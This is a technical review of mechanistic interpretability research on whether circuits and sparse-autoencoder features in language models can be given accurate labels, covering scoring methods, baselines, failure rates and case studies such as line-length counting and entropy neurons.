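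Both tests measure whether the features in a group resemble one another and differ from the rest of the graph. A group can pass both and still explain nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that one feature is active when a number ends in 9 and another when a number is close to 60. In ordinary text, the strongest examples of both might be dates and prices, so both get the description "digits in dates and prices". The pipeline groups them, and a judge can easily tell them from features for the plus sign. In a sum, though, the first feature helps determine the last digit of the answer and the second its rough size. The label is true of both features but leaves out their readout, which is the only thing that would explain the sum.

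The pipeline also had little chance of finding the readout. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores each feature's layer and position and the connections between features, although those connections make the graph a circuit. Its instructions also require group names to come from the feature descriptions, so a carrying step that only appears when several features work together would never get a name.

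The team hoped to recover the arithmetic pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma-2-2B may not add in quite the same way, which slightly weakens the comparison. But the labels "digit tokens" and "plus sign" would not explain how any model adds two numbers.

ADAG produced more informative labels for addition because its profiles come from the task itself. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they could see which sums each cluster took part in. Two of the labels for the circuit that adds 18 and 24 are "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums", which describe quantities that could help with the answer.

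The labels still fall short as explanations. The "sums near 42" cluster is also active for sums near 140, and removing it barely changed the probability of "42". Removing the even-sums cluster made the wrong answers 41 and 43 slightly more likely, which fits its label. But removing any single cluster or doubling its activity never changed the model's top answer, perhaps because many clusters contribute to the same sum.

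### One cluster with three labels

ADAG's cluster C16 has the opposite problem, because its effect is large but its name is unsettled. Arora and colleagues found it while studying a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give unsafe advice about medication. They traced the model's circuits on 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. They then used the original prompt to test each cluster, setting its activity to zero or doubling it and generating 50 replies each time. A language model judged the replies, and rated 28% of those generated without any intervention as unsafe.

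| Cluster and its label | Unsafe replies, cluster set to zero | Unsafe replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| C3, "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| C16, "urgent medication reminders" | 0% | 52% |
| C8, "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| C10, "safety refusal trigger" | 28% | 66% |

The model gave much more unsafe advice without C3, as the circuit's label suggests it would. C16 has an equally clear effect in the other direction. When the team removed it, none of the model's 50 replies was unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. All 50 were readable English, so a breakdown of the model does not explain the lack of unsafe advice. Amplifying C16 almost doubled the rate of unsafe replies.

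*ADAG* labels C16 "urgent medication reminders" in its table but "medical pronouns" in its text, which then suggests a third role. C16 acts mainly at the final token, just before the reply begins, so its neurons may be responsible for following instructions in general. If so, C16 is not specific to medicine, and the model gives unsafe advice partly because it is doing what the user asked.

These three readings lead to different predictions. If C16 helps the model follow instructions, removing it should also spoil replies to harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe. If it deals with medication reminders, removing it should not affect the recipe. This test requires no new method, but until someone runs it, C16 is a good example of an unlabelled circuit.

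The correlations do not settle the matter either. Across the 150 variants, the rate of unsafe advice tended to be lower where C16 contributed more (a correlation of −0.41), which might suggest that C16 protects against such advice, but the intervention on the original prompt suggests that C16 makes it more likely.

Other labels in the table have similar problems. The label "safety refusal trigger" suggests that doubling the cluster would make the model refuse more often, but the share of unsafe replies rose from 28% to 66%. In the work on state capitals, *ADAG* calls one cluster "Los Angeles California" in one place and "state tokens" in another. The first name seems better, since the cluster appears in the circuit for Sacramento but not in those for Austin and Atlanta.

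One reason for these inconsistencies is that ADAG never scores the short labels. Its simulators test longer descriptions of inputs and outputs, and a language model then compresses those descriptions into a few words. A description can therefore score well while the label people read is wrong or too broad.

### High scores for random networks

A label can also score high when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the random networks. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team scored the labels by fuzzing.

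In many of these settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. The results overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest the trained network did noticeably better. Scores did fall to near chance in one comparison case, where the team gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

The likely explanation is that a random network still treats a given word consistently. If "cat" always enters as the same list of numbers, even random weights will turn it into a recognisable pattern, and the autoencoder can find a feature for it. The label "the word cat" is then accurate and easy to test. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens, even in late layers. In trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as they would be if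 they represented more abstract concepts.

Researchers need to compare an average label score with the score from a random network before treating it as evidence of learned computation. This does not mean that features from trained models are meaningless, as Heap and colleagues point out. The problem is less serious for the features in a circuit, since researchers have selected them for their effect on a behaviour. But a separate experiment measures that effect, and a high label score is not further evidence of it.

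### Cases where the feature should be active but is not

Top-activating passages show where a feature is active, but not where it should be active but isn't. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may respond to only some harmful requests, even if every passage a researcher reads fits the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features miss passages they should respond to in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collected 15 activating passages for each feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

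They left the label out on purpose. If someone writes test passages from a label and the feature stays inactive, either the label or the feature could be at fault. Basing the new passages on ones that activate the feature avoids this ambiguity, as long as the new passages are similar to them.

The team checked this by showing annotators a mixture of passages without saying where each came from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

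Tian and colleagues studied features from an autoencoder with a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of the features they studied, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These shares are small, but the researchers had already excluded about 80% of the features they sampled, because those were too rare or did not respond to shortened passages. Their results may therefore describe the simpler features better than the rest.

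Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity: 0.85 to 0.87 for autoencoders with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. One known cause is that training rewards using few features at once, so a general feature such as "mathematics" may stay inactive on a passage about algebra if a more specific "algebra" feature already covers it. A researcher who traced a circuit on such a passage would not find the "mathematics" feature, and might wrongly conclude that the model was not using the general concept.

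### Testing a group by swapping it

The Dallas experiment tested a label by replacing one state with another and checking the answer. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) does this on a large scale. For each graph, a language model writes a few similar prompts about related concepts, and fixed rules then group the graph's features by the tokens where they are most active across those prompts. One feature seemed to respond to the word "is" on the Dallas prompt, but on the other prompts it was active on various small words just before "capital", so its label became "say capital".

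The team then suppressed the groups for one answer, amplified those for another and checked whether the model gave the new answer. They ran the same test on random features outside the labelled groups, and on the most influential features regardless of label. The percentages show how often the swap worked:

| Question | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
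| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The gaps are wide enough to show that the labels pick out something specific, but not that each individual label is right, because the team tried up to seven combinations of groups for every swap, at various strengths, and counted the best result. The controls also had several attempts. Performance varies a great deal by subject, and more than four in five swaps failed for paintings.

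This test is more demanding than a detection score, because a group of features that merely look alike would not redirect the answer. But it works only when researchers can say what the group stands for and find a replacement. They can replace Texas with California, but for a cluster like C16 they would first have to decide what it represents.

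## How often do circuits resist labelling?

Nobody seems to have measured how often circuits resist labelling. Measuring this would mean taking a large sample of circuits with a proven effect, having people try to label each one, and counting the failures. The thousands of circuits in the unlabelled collection by Marks and colleagues could serve as a sample.

Researchers have published counts related to a failure rate, such as the number of prompts that gave some insight, nodes placed in a named group, and single features with an accurate label. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some of the newest figures on single features in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They analysed 3.9 million autoencoder features from six language models and picked out those that respond to only one word. The table gives the measurements closest to a failure rate.

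| Source | Unit | Model | Result | Out of | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts that gave "satisfying insight" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter | Prompts the team tried, number not given | The researchers |
| Patel and colleagues | Features in groups made by people | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 per graph | Roughly 585 per graph, 15 graphs | Human annotators |
| Patel and colleagues | Features in groups made by the pipeline | Gemma-2-2B | 207.5 per graph | Roughly 585 per graph, 15 graphs | GPT-5 mini |
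| Patel and colleagues | Transcoder features in groups, questions about capitals | Gemma-2-2B | 60.2% | 44.6 per graph, 100 graphs | GPT-5 mini |
| Patel and colleagues | Neurons in groups, same questions | Gemma-2-2B | 21.6% | 148.1 per graph, 100 graphs | GPT-5 mini |
| Patel and colleagues | Interesting graphs of Wikipedia sentences | Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 10 that people read, from 1,000 | GPT-5.4, then people |
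| Ameisen and colleagues | Influence that starts at error nodes | An 18-layer test model | 39% | All influence on the output in one example graph | Calculation |
| Cho and colleagues | One-word features whose label contains the word | GPT-2 Small | 64% | 364 features | Text match |
| Patel and colleagues | Correct matches between a feature and its description | Gemma-2-2B | 79.9% | Ten-way choices on 15 graphs | GPT-5 mini |

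### A quarter of the prompts

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to covering whole circuits, but it is an impression, not a measured failure rate of 75%. Lindsey and colleagues say the share of prompts with satisfying results is difficult to quantify precisely, and they give neither a count of prompts nor a rule for what counted as satisfying. They also chose the prompts. People looking for interesting mechanisms will probably try prompts where they expect to find them, so the share could be lower for ordinary text.

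The other three quarters may include several kinds of failure. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, where the model correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph contains a feature with a good label, which is active on tokens that follow "(b)" when B is the correct answer. The labels are fine here, but the graph is missing the part of the circuit that works out that 1945 is correct, because that step depends on the attention layers, and the method treats their behaviour as given.

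In another case, the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had set off the refusal and had no circuit to label. Nobody has said how many of the unsatisfying prompts led to a circuit with a demonstrated effect.

Researchers may sometimes fail to find a mechanism because the model doesn't use it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the last word of the second line are often active before it starts that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned ahead.

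Counting the named and unnamed circuits in published work would not show how often circuits resist labelling, because researchers mostly publish the ones they understand. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases a biased sample. They believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they did not register their guesses beforehand or run a blinded comparison.

The search through Wikipedia sentences was even more selective. It found two interesting graphs out of 1,000, but nobody read 990 of them, so 0.2% is not a reliable estimate of how common such graphs are. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each graph on criteria such as whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. A graph made up of exactly the expected groups was meant to score low on unexpectedness, so a perfectly labelled graph could easily fail the screening.

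The scoring also disadvantaged unlabelled circuits. GPT-5.4 saw the names of the groups and some descriptions of influential features, and had to justify every score by naming specific ones. It would have had little reason to pick out an influential set of features that the pipeline had failed to name. Both graphs that people found interesting had clear names. One was for the highway sentence, with its river features. The other was for a prompt where the model had to complete the name of an Academy Award, and it had a separate group for each of several award categories.

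### Nodes left out of the groups

People grouped about 6% of the features in the 15 graphs they annotated, while the pipeline grouped about 35%. This does not show that people could not name the other 94%. The graphs come from a demonstration of a circuit-tracing tool, and the annotators made fewer than seven groups per graph, about as many as fit in a readable diagram.

People also skip features that are easy to name but do not explain much. Lindsey and colleagues call these parts of a circuit "boring". In a graph for an addition problem, many features seem to represent only that the prompt is about numbers, and many others make the model more likely to answer with a number. These features are necessary, but they do not help explain which number the model outputs.

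The pipeline deliberately leaves some nameable features ungrouped. GPT-5 mini is instructed to put prepositions, articles, punctuation and other grammatical features under "Ungrouped" in almost all cases, so even a feature with a clear label, such as "say 'of'", ends up there. Features with no apparent connection to the prompt also go there, and according to the instructions, "Ungrouped" is not a failure.

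In the pipeline's final step, GPT-5 mini cleaned up the groups, reducing the number of features they contained from 250.1 to 207.5 per graph. This removed about 43 features per graph from named groups that the model had just assigned them to.

The grouped share can also be too high. Another instruction is to put a borderline feature into a plausible existing group instead of leaving it out, so some of the 207.5 features may be in groups whose names fit them poorly. Nobody has counted how many.

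The percentages also depend on how many weak nodes the researchers keep. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on different numbers of features from the same 15 graphs. It grouped 54% of the 50 most influential features, 44% of the top 200 and 35% of the full set.

Ameisen and colleagues show how much pruning can shrink a graph. Their graph for one acronym had 236 nodes at the mildest setting, 137 at the next, 55 at the default and 27 at the strictest. If a researcher could name the same 20 nodes in each version, she would have labelled 8% of the largest graph and 74% of the smallest, with no change in what she understood.

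The comparison between transcoder features and neurons has the same problem. Patel and colleagues took the low share of grouped neurons to suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. However, they kept about 148 neurons per graph but only about 45 transcoder features, so the neuron graphs had room for many more weak nodes. The number of grouped nodes was similar, at 32.1 neurons and 26.8 features.

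They kept more neurons to make these two numbers comparable, which suggests that a shorter list would have contained fewer neurons they could group. Some of the gap is therefore probably real. For a question about Burlington, the pipeline produced a group for Vermont in the transcoder graph but not in the neuron graph. Measuring the gap would require comparing the two methods on graphs that explain the same share of the model's output.

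### Activity that no feature covers

People have nothing to label in an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues measure how much these nodes matter with two scores. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that, when traced all the way back, starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes.

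One of their example graphs, made with the transcoder whose features can write to many layers, has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Error nodes therefore supply 20% of the weighted inputs but 39% of the influence on the output. The second figure is larger because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, only 64% of the influence on a two-step path is free of errors, and only 51% on a three-step path.

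When the team used a separate transcoder for each layer on the same prompt, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37, probably because these graphs have longer paths. On a different prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the other kind.

These scores come from single graphs that the team chose as illustrations, and the share varies between prompts and models. The team's largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with three times as many features still had an error of 21.7%. The gap is also larger when the transcoder runs without error nodes to correct it. On test prompts that the 18-layer model had answered correctly but without great confidence, the transcoder, when run this way, chose the same next token only half the time.

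The share of influence from error nodes is a poor measure of how many circuits lack a name. A larger dictionary might turn some of the activity in error nodes into features that are easy to label and some into features that nobody can describe. A circuit with no error nodes can also be unlabelled.

### Labels for single features

When a label fails, it is usually hard to tell whether the feature has no simple description or the labeller missed it. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by studying features that each respond only to one word and its variants, so the right label is obviously that word. They found 364 such features in GPT-2 Small, and the automatically written label contained the word for 64% of them.

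The other 36% are among the easiest features to name. A few of their labels may describe the word without using it, but many are probably poor labels, so a failed label is weak evidence that a feature cannot be named. The result also depends on how strictly the researchers defined these features. With their loosest definition, which included fragments of words, the share was 52% of 7,171 features, and with the strictest it was 81% of 148.

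For features that respond to several words, only 8% of labels passed the test, which looks in the label for the word that activates the feature most strongly. Some of the other 92% may still be correct. "European capitals", for example, could be a correct label but would fail if the strongest word was "Paris".

Even the number of one-word features is hard to determine. Cho and colleagues report that such features make up 1.48% of those in GPT-2 Small, but they divide the 364 found across all 12 layers by the 24,576 features in a single layer. Dividing by the features in all 12 layers gives 0.12%. In LlamaScope, a family of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, the team found almost none with the same search, but found 2,872 when they searched for features whose directions line up with particular words in the model's vocabulary.

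Patel and colleagues tested a broader range of labels. A judge who saw the evidence for a feature picked the correct description from ten options 79.9% of the time. Some mistakes may come from bad descriptions, and others from two features in the same graph having almost the same meaning. On graphs for addition problems, the judge was right 73% of the time.

Some accepted labels are also wrong. Ameisen and colleagues thought that one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but its activity on a full set of addition problems showed that it responded more narrowly, to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They made many such mistakes with arithmetic, where they could check every case, and they expect the problem to be worse in areas such as refusals.

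These rates for single features can't be converted into a rate for circuits. If each feature has an 80% chance of a correct label and mistakes are independent, a circuit of ten features has about an 11% chance of having all its labels correct. But a researcher can often name a circuit without understanding every feature in it, as with the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan graph. A circuit can also be hard to name even when its features are understood, as happened on addition, where under 1% of the pipeline's group names described an arithmetic mechanism.

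### How to measure the rate

A proper survey would start with behaviours that nobody picked for being interesting, for example by sampling predictions at random from ordinary text and conversations. Existing studies have filtered predictions in ways that could affect the result. Patel and colleagues dropped those to which the model gave a probability above 80%, to avoid uninteresting ones, while Marks and colleagues kept only confident predictions. A survey should include both confident and less confident predictions and report them separately.

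The researchers would also have to decide whether common behaviours should count more. A random sample of predictions contains many examples of common behaviours, so it would measure how much of the model's everyday activity people can name. If the researchers sorted predictions into clusters and took one from each, every behaviour would count equally. The two methods could give very different rates if rare behaviours are harder to explain.

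Next, researchers would trace a circuit for each behaviour and test it on new prompts, using more than one kind of ablation. They would have to choose the faithfulness formula beforehand. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examines the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, and finds that its score depends substantially on how researchers average it and is systematically higher for one of the two name orders.

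Whether a circuit qualifies can depend on how its results are averaged. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model scores the right answer 10 points above the wrong one on the first prompt, and the circuit scores it 9 points above. On the second prompt, the gaps are 1 point and 0.2 points. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives 84%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 55%. If the survey accepts circuits above 80%, this one qualifies only under the first formula.

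Tracing circuits with more than one dictionary would also be sensible. Cho and colleagues removed one-word features and checked how the word's rank changed among the model's possible next tokens. With LlamaScope features, the word returned to near its old rank 96–98% of the time. Removing features from other families did more lasting damage, even on the same base model. A survey with a single dictionary might reject or accept many circuits because of the autoencoder's training.

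Labellers should see each circuit's activating passages, promoted tokens and connections, but not the results of any intervention. At least two labellers should work on each circuit independently. Two hours per circuit would be a reasonable limit, since labelling a graph by hand usually takes no longer than that.

The survey should include some circuits for which the right response is known, without telling the labellers which ones. Random sets of features would show how often labellers invent a convincing label for something that has none. Synthetic circuits like those in the tests by Shi and colleagues would show how often they miss a mechanism that has a simple description.

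The labels would then have to predict the results of new interventions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why testing labels on passages alone is not enough. Prompts show how a model responds to combinations of activity that occur naturally, but an intervention can create combinations that never occur naturally. Two models could therefore behave identically on every prompt in a dataset and still react in opposite ways to the same intervention. Their proof covers any score calculated only from activations and outputs on the observed prompts.

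In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". When features were ranked by how their activity varies with the output, removing the top feature hardly changed this probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after finishing their main analysis, but the problem was general. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect of removing a feature in 91–97% of cases where removal had an effect, compared with 17–35% for a simple statistical fit to the activations.

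They used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to measure the effects. A survey of circuits likewise needs separate evidence for writing labels and for testing them. The researchers should also fix the layer and strength of each intervention in advance. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. That is acceptable for showing that a mechanism exists, but in a survey it would make labels look more successful than they are.

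To test a label, someone who has seen only that label could predict the result of each intervention from four options. Suppose each circuit gets ten new interventions and a label passes if at least six predictions are correct. Pure guessing would pass about 2% of the time. If a language model makes the predictions, it should not be the one that wrote the labels, and the same model should judge every circuit. The choice of model matters because when Patel and colleagues had different models judge the same human-made groups, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right feature about eight percentage points less often than GPT-5 mini.

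The results might look like this:

| Stage (invented figures) | Number |
|---|---|
| Predictions in the sample | 500 |
| Circuits that pass the tests of their effect | 300 |
| Circuits for which someone offers a label | 240 |
| Circuits with a label that predicts new interventions | 180 |

Of the 300 circuits, 120 would count as unlabelled, a rate of 40% with a margin of error of about five or six percentage points. That includes 60 circuits for which people offered labels that turned out to be wrong. Counting only the circuits for which nobody offered a label would give 20%. The 200 predictions without a verified circuit should appear separately, since nobody had anything to label. If two people each spent two hours on every circuit, the labelling would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of full-time work for one person.

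The 120 failures would be circuits that these people could not name in two hours with this evidence. The researchers could give the same circuits to a new group with different evidence, such as each circuit's activity across a family of related prompts, and count how many still had no label that worked.

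## Which circuits became nameable once researchers looked differently?

In several cases, researchers could not say what a group of features or neurons did until they changed the unit they examined, the evidence they used or the part of the model they searched. They could then describe the readout as, for example, a number of characters or a level of confidence.

### Ten features for one number

Emails, code and old documents often have a maximum line length, so a language model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more, including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit. A person can see the margin, but the model receives only a list of token numbers,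 which do not give the length of each token.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They first tried patching and probes (small models that predict a quantity from the activations), without dictionary features. This went badly because they did not know which quantities to look for. Some of their probes targeted a blend of line width and current position, two quantities the model stores separately. A dictionary then gave them dozens of features vaguely related to newlines and line-wrapped text, but they could not tell from the passages that activated each feature how the features differed.

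The features made sense once the team tested them on artificial data. They removed the newlines from ordinary prose, put them back at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged each feature's activity at each number of characters since the last newline. The activity of ten features rose and fell smoothly as that number increased. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

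An invented example shows how such fuzzy ranges can encode an exact number. Each of three features has an activity of 1 at the centre of its range, falling evenly to 0 ten characters away. The estimate is the average of the three centres, weighted by activity:

| Characters so far | P (25–45) | Q (35–55) | R (45–65) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 45 = 42 |
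| 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 48 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 55 = 48 |
| 52 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 55 = 52 |

An activity of 0.7 in Q alone could mean 42 or 48 characters, and the other two features are needed to tell which. The count is therefore read from all three features together. "Between 35 and 55 characters" is a correct label for Q, but it is too vague to explain a line break, which can depend on a single character.

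In the real model, the ranges get wider as the count rises, and two or three features are usually active at once. Because neighbouring ranges overlap, the activations move along a curve as the line gets longer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. A probe that uses a single direction also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a researcher who stopped there would have misunderstood how the model stores the number.

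### How the model compares two counts

The model also needs the line width to predict a line break, and it stores this width on a second curve at the newline tokens. An attention head compares the two. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, then copies more information from the tokens whose keys line up better with the query.

A simplified version puts both counts on a circle, with two degrees per character. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a line width of 50 at 100 degrees. If a head turns the count by 16 degrees, the two coincide. The score is the cosine of the angle still between them:

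| Characters so far | Line width | Characters remaining | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 82 | 90 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.72 |
| 42 | 90 | 48 | 0.17 |

The score is highest when eight characters remain, whatever the line width. This would not work if the model stored each count along a straight line, because a head would in effect multiply the two counts, and the product keeps rising as either one grows.

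Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something very similar. Before one of these heads applies its weights, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the best matches are close to 1, and each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

One head cannot determine how many characters remain, because its output can be the same on both sides of its peak. For example, one of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. Later features combine this distance with the length of the likely next word. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature is active when the next word would exceed the limit. Its two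 largest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for being near the end of the line.

To test this account, the team removed the six directions, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. The team could also change whether the model started a new line by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count.

They also used the account to predict a mistake. In listings of code changes, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks a place to start counting from. The team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length. The heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and a newline was no longer the model's top prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction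 were separators or related to code. This is strong evidence for the account, because nobody reading the features' labels would have expected "@@" to affect line breaks.

Researchers still can't explain some of the mechanism, including how the model settles on one line width when earlier lines differ in length. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits an idealised helix to a model's activations on the same task. The helix accounts for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix had little effect on line breaks within the shorter range, so a simple curve can fit the activations fairly well without being essential to the prediction.

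### Days of the week in a circle

Gurnee and colleagues knew which quantity they were studying, so they could generate text for every possible count. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had earlier searched for groups of this kind without choosing a quantity first (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

The team needed a way to tell a real multi-dimensional feature from several ordinary features side by side. They call a feature reducible if it splits into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds with one direction each. Points on a circle can't be split in either way. A point at the far right of the circle must have a height of zero, so the two coordinates are not independent. At most other points both coordinates are active, so they occur together. The team therefore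 treats the circle as a single feature with two dimensions.

Researchers grouped autoencoder features with similar directions and rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. One feature in the first group might be labeled "Monday", which is true but leaves out Monday's position in the cycle.

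The team then tested whether larger models use such circles, with prompts like "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 of these questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 and Llama got 143. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day or month to another position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question with a different starting point. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

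A model may store a cyclic concept as a circle in its activations without using the circle to calculate. GPT-2 has such a circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, about what guessing would give. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study of Llama by Feucht and colleagues from the same year as evidence that models can do this.

Gupta and colleagues also questioned what the circle stands for. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size.

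The researchers then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Shifts of the same size in a different direction, taken from the difference between late and early times, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day mostly outside the plane of the circle.

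When the team moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of this pattern arises because each day's name is a single token, and the team does not know how reliably such flat regions indicate states that the model uses. Even so, "which day of the week" now looks like a better label than "time of the week". The name needed correcting even though researchers had already shown that the circle had an effect.

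### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Even when researchers study the right unit, they may miss what it does because they expect its output to be a word or topic. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2's last layer that have unusually large output weights but hardly change any token's score directly. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. Katz and Belinkov had speculated that these neurons might just add a constant to the model's activations.

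For some neurons in GPT-2 Small, a list of the tokens they promote does not show what they do. A matrix turns the model's 768-dimensional activations into token scores, and it shrinks about a dozen directions almost to zero. These neurons write almost entirely into those directions. The list still has a top ten, but the differences between the scores are tiny, so a label based on them would be misleading.

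The neurons work through normalisation, which rescales the final activations to a standard size before the model computes the scores. In an invented example, the activations have a visible part, which affects the scores, and a hidden part, which does not. The visible part has length 3, and normalisation rescales the total length to 5. The gap between the scores of the two possible next tokens equals the length of the visible part after rescaling.

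| | Hidden part | Total length before rescaling | Visible part after rescaling | Probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 0 | 3 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Neuron active | 4 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 3 | 95.3% |

The neuron adds only to the hidden part, but this increases the total length, so normalisation shrinks the visible part. The two scores move closer together and the model becomes less confident, but its top choice stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues call such neurons entropy neurons because entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

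To test this explanation, the researchers fixed neurons at their average activity, first with normalisation responding as usual and then with the rescaling factor held at its original value. Holding the factor constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it made the effect of fixing six entropy neurons much smaller, which means that much of these neurons' influence passes through normalisation. The team found the same kind of neuron in several other model families, in models with up to seven billion parameters.

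One of these neurons matters when text repeats. GPT-2 becomes very confident when it sees the same 100 tokens a second time. When the researchers stopped this neuron from rising above its average level during the first pass, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally limits the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right but avoids a large loss when it is wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly continued "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

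For another kind of neuron, the promoted tokens have a clear pattern but can still mislead. When the model is unsure, its predictions move closer to each token's overall frequency in ordinary text. One neuron in Pythia-410M causes this shift, although it promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. "Promotes rare words" would fairly describe this neuron's direct output but would leave out that the neuron lowers the model's confidence.

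### Features that are active too often

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features that are rarely active, but some of their features, called dense features, are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. The passages that activate a dense feature seem to have little in common. Some researchers suspected that dense features were a side effect of training, and one team added a penalty to get rid of them.

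Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested in Gemma-2-2B whether training itself causes dense features. They removed all the directions used by the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder again learned many dense features. If training itself were the cause, dense features should have returned in both cases.

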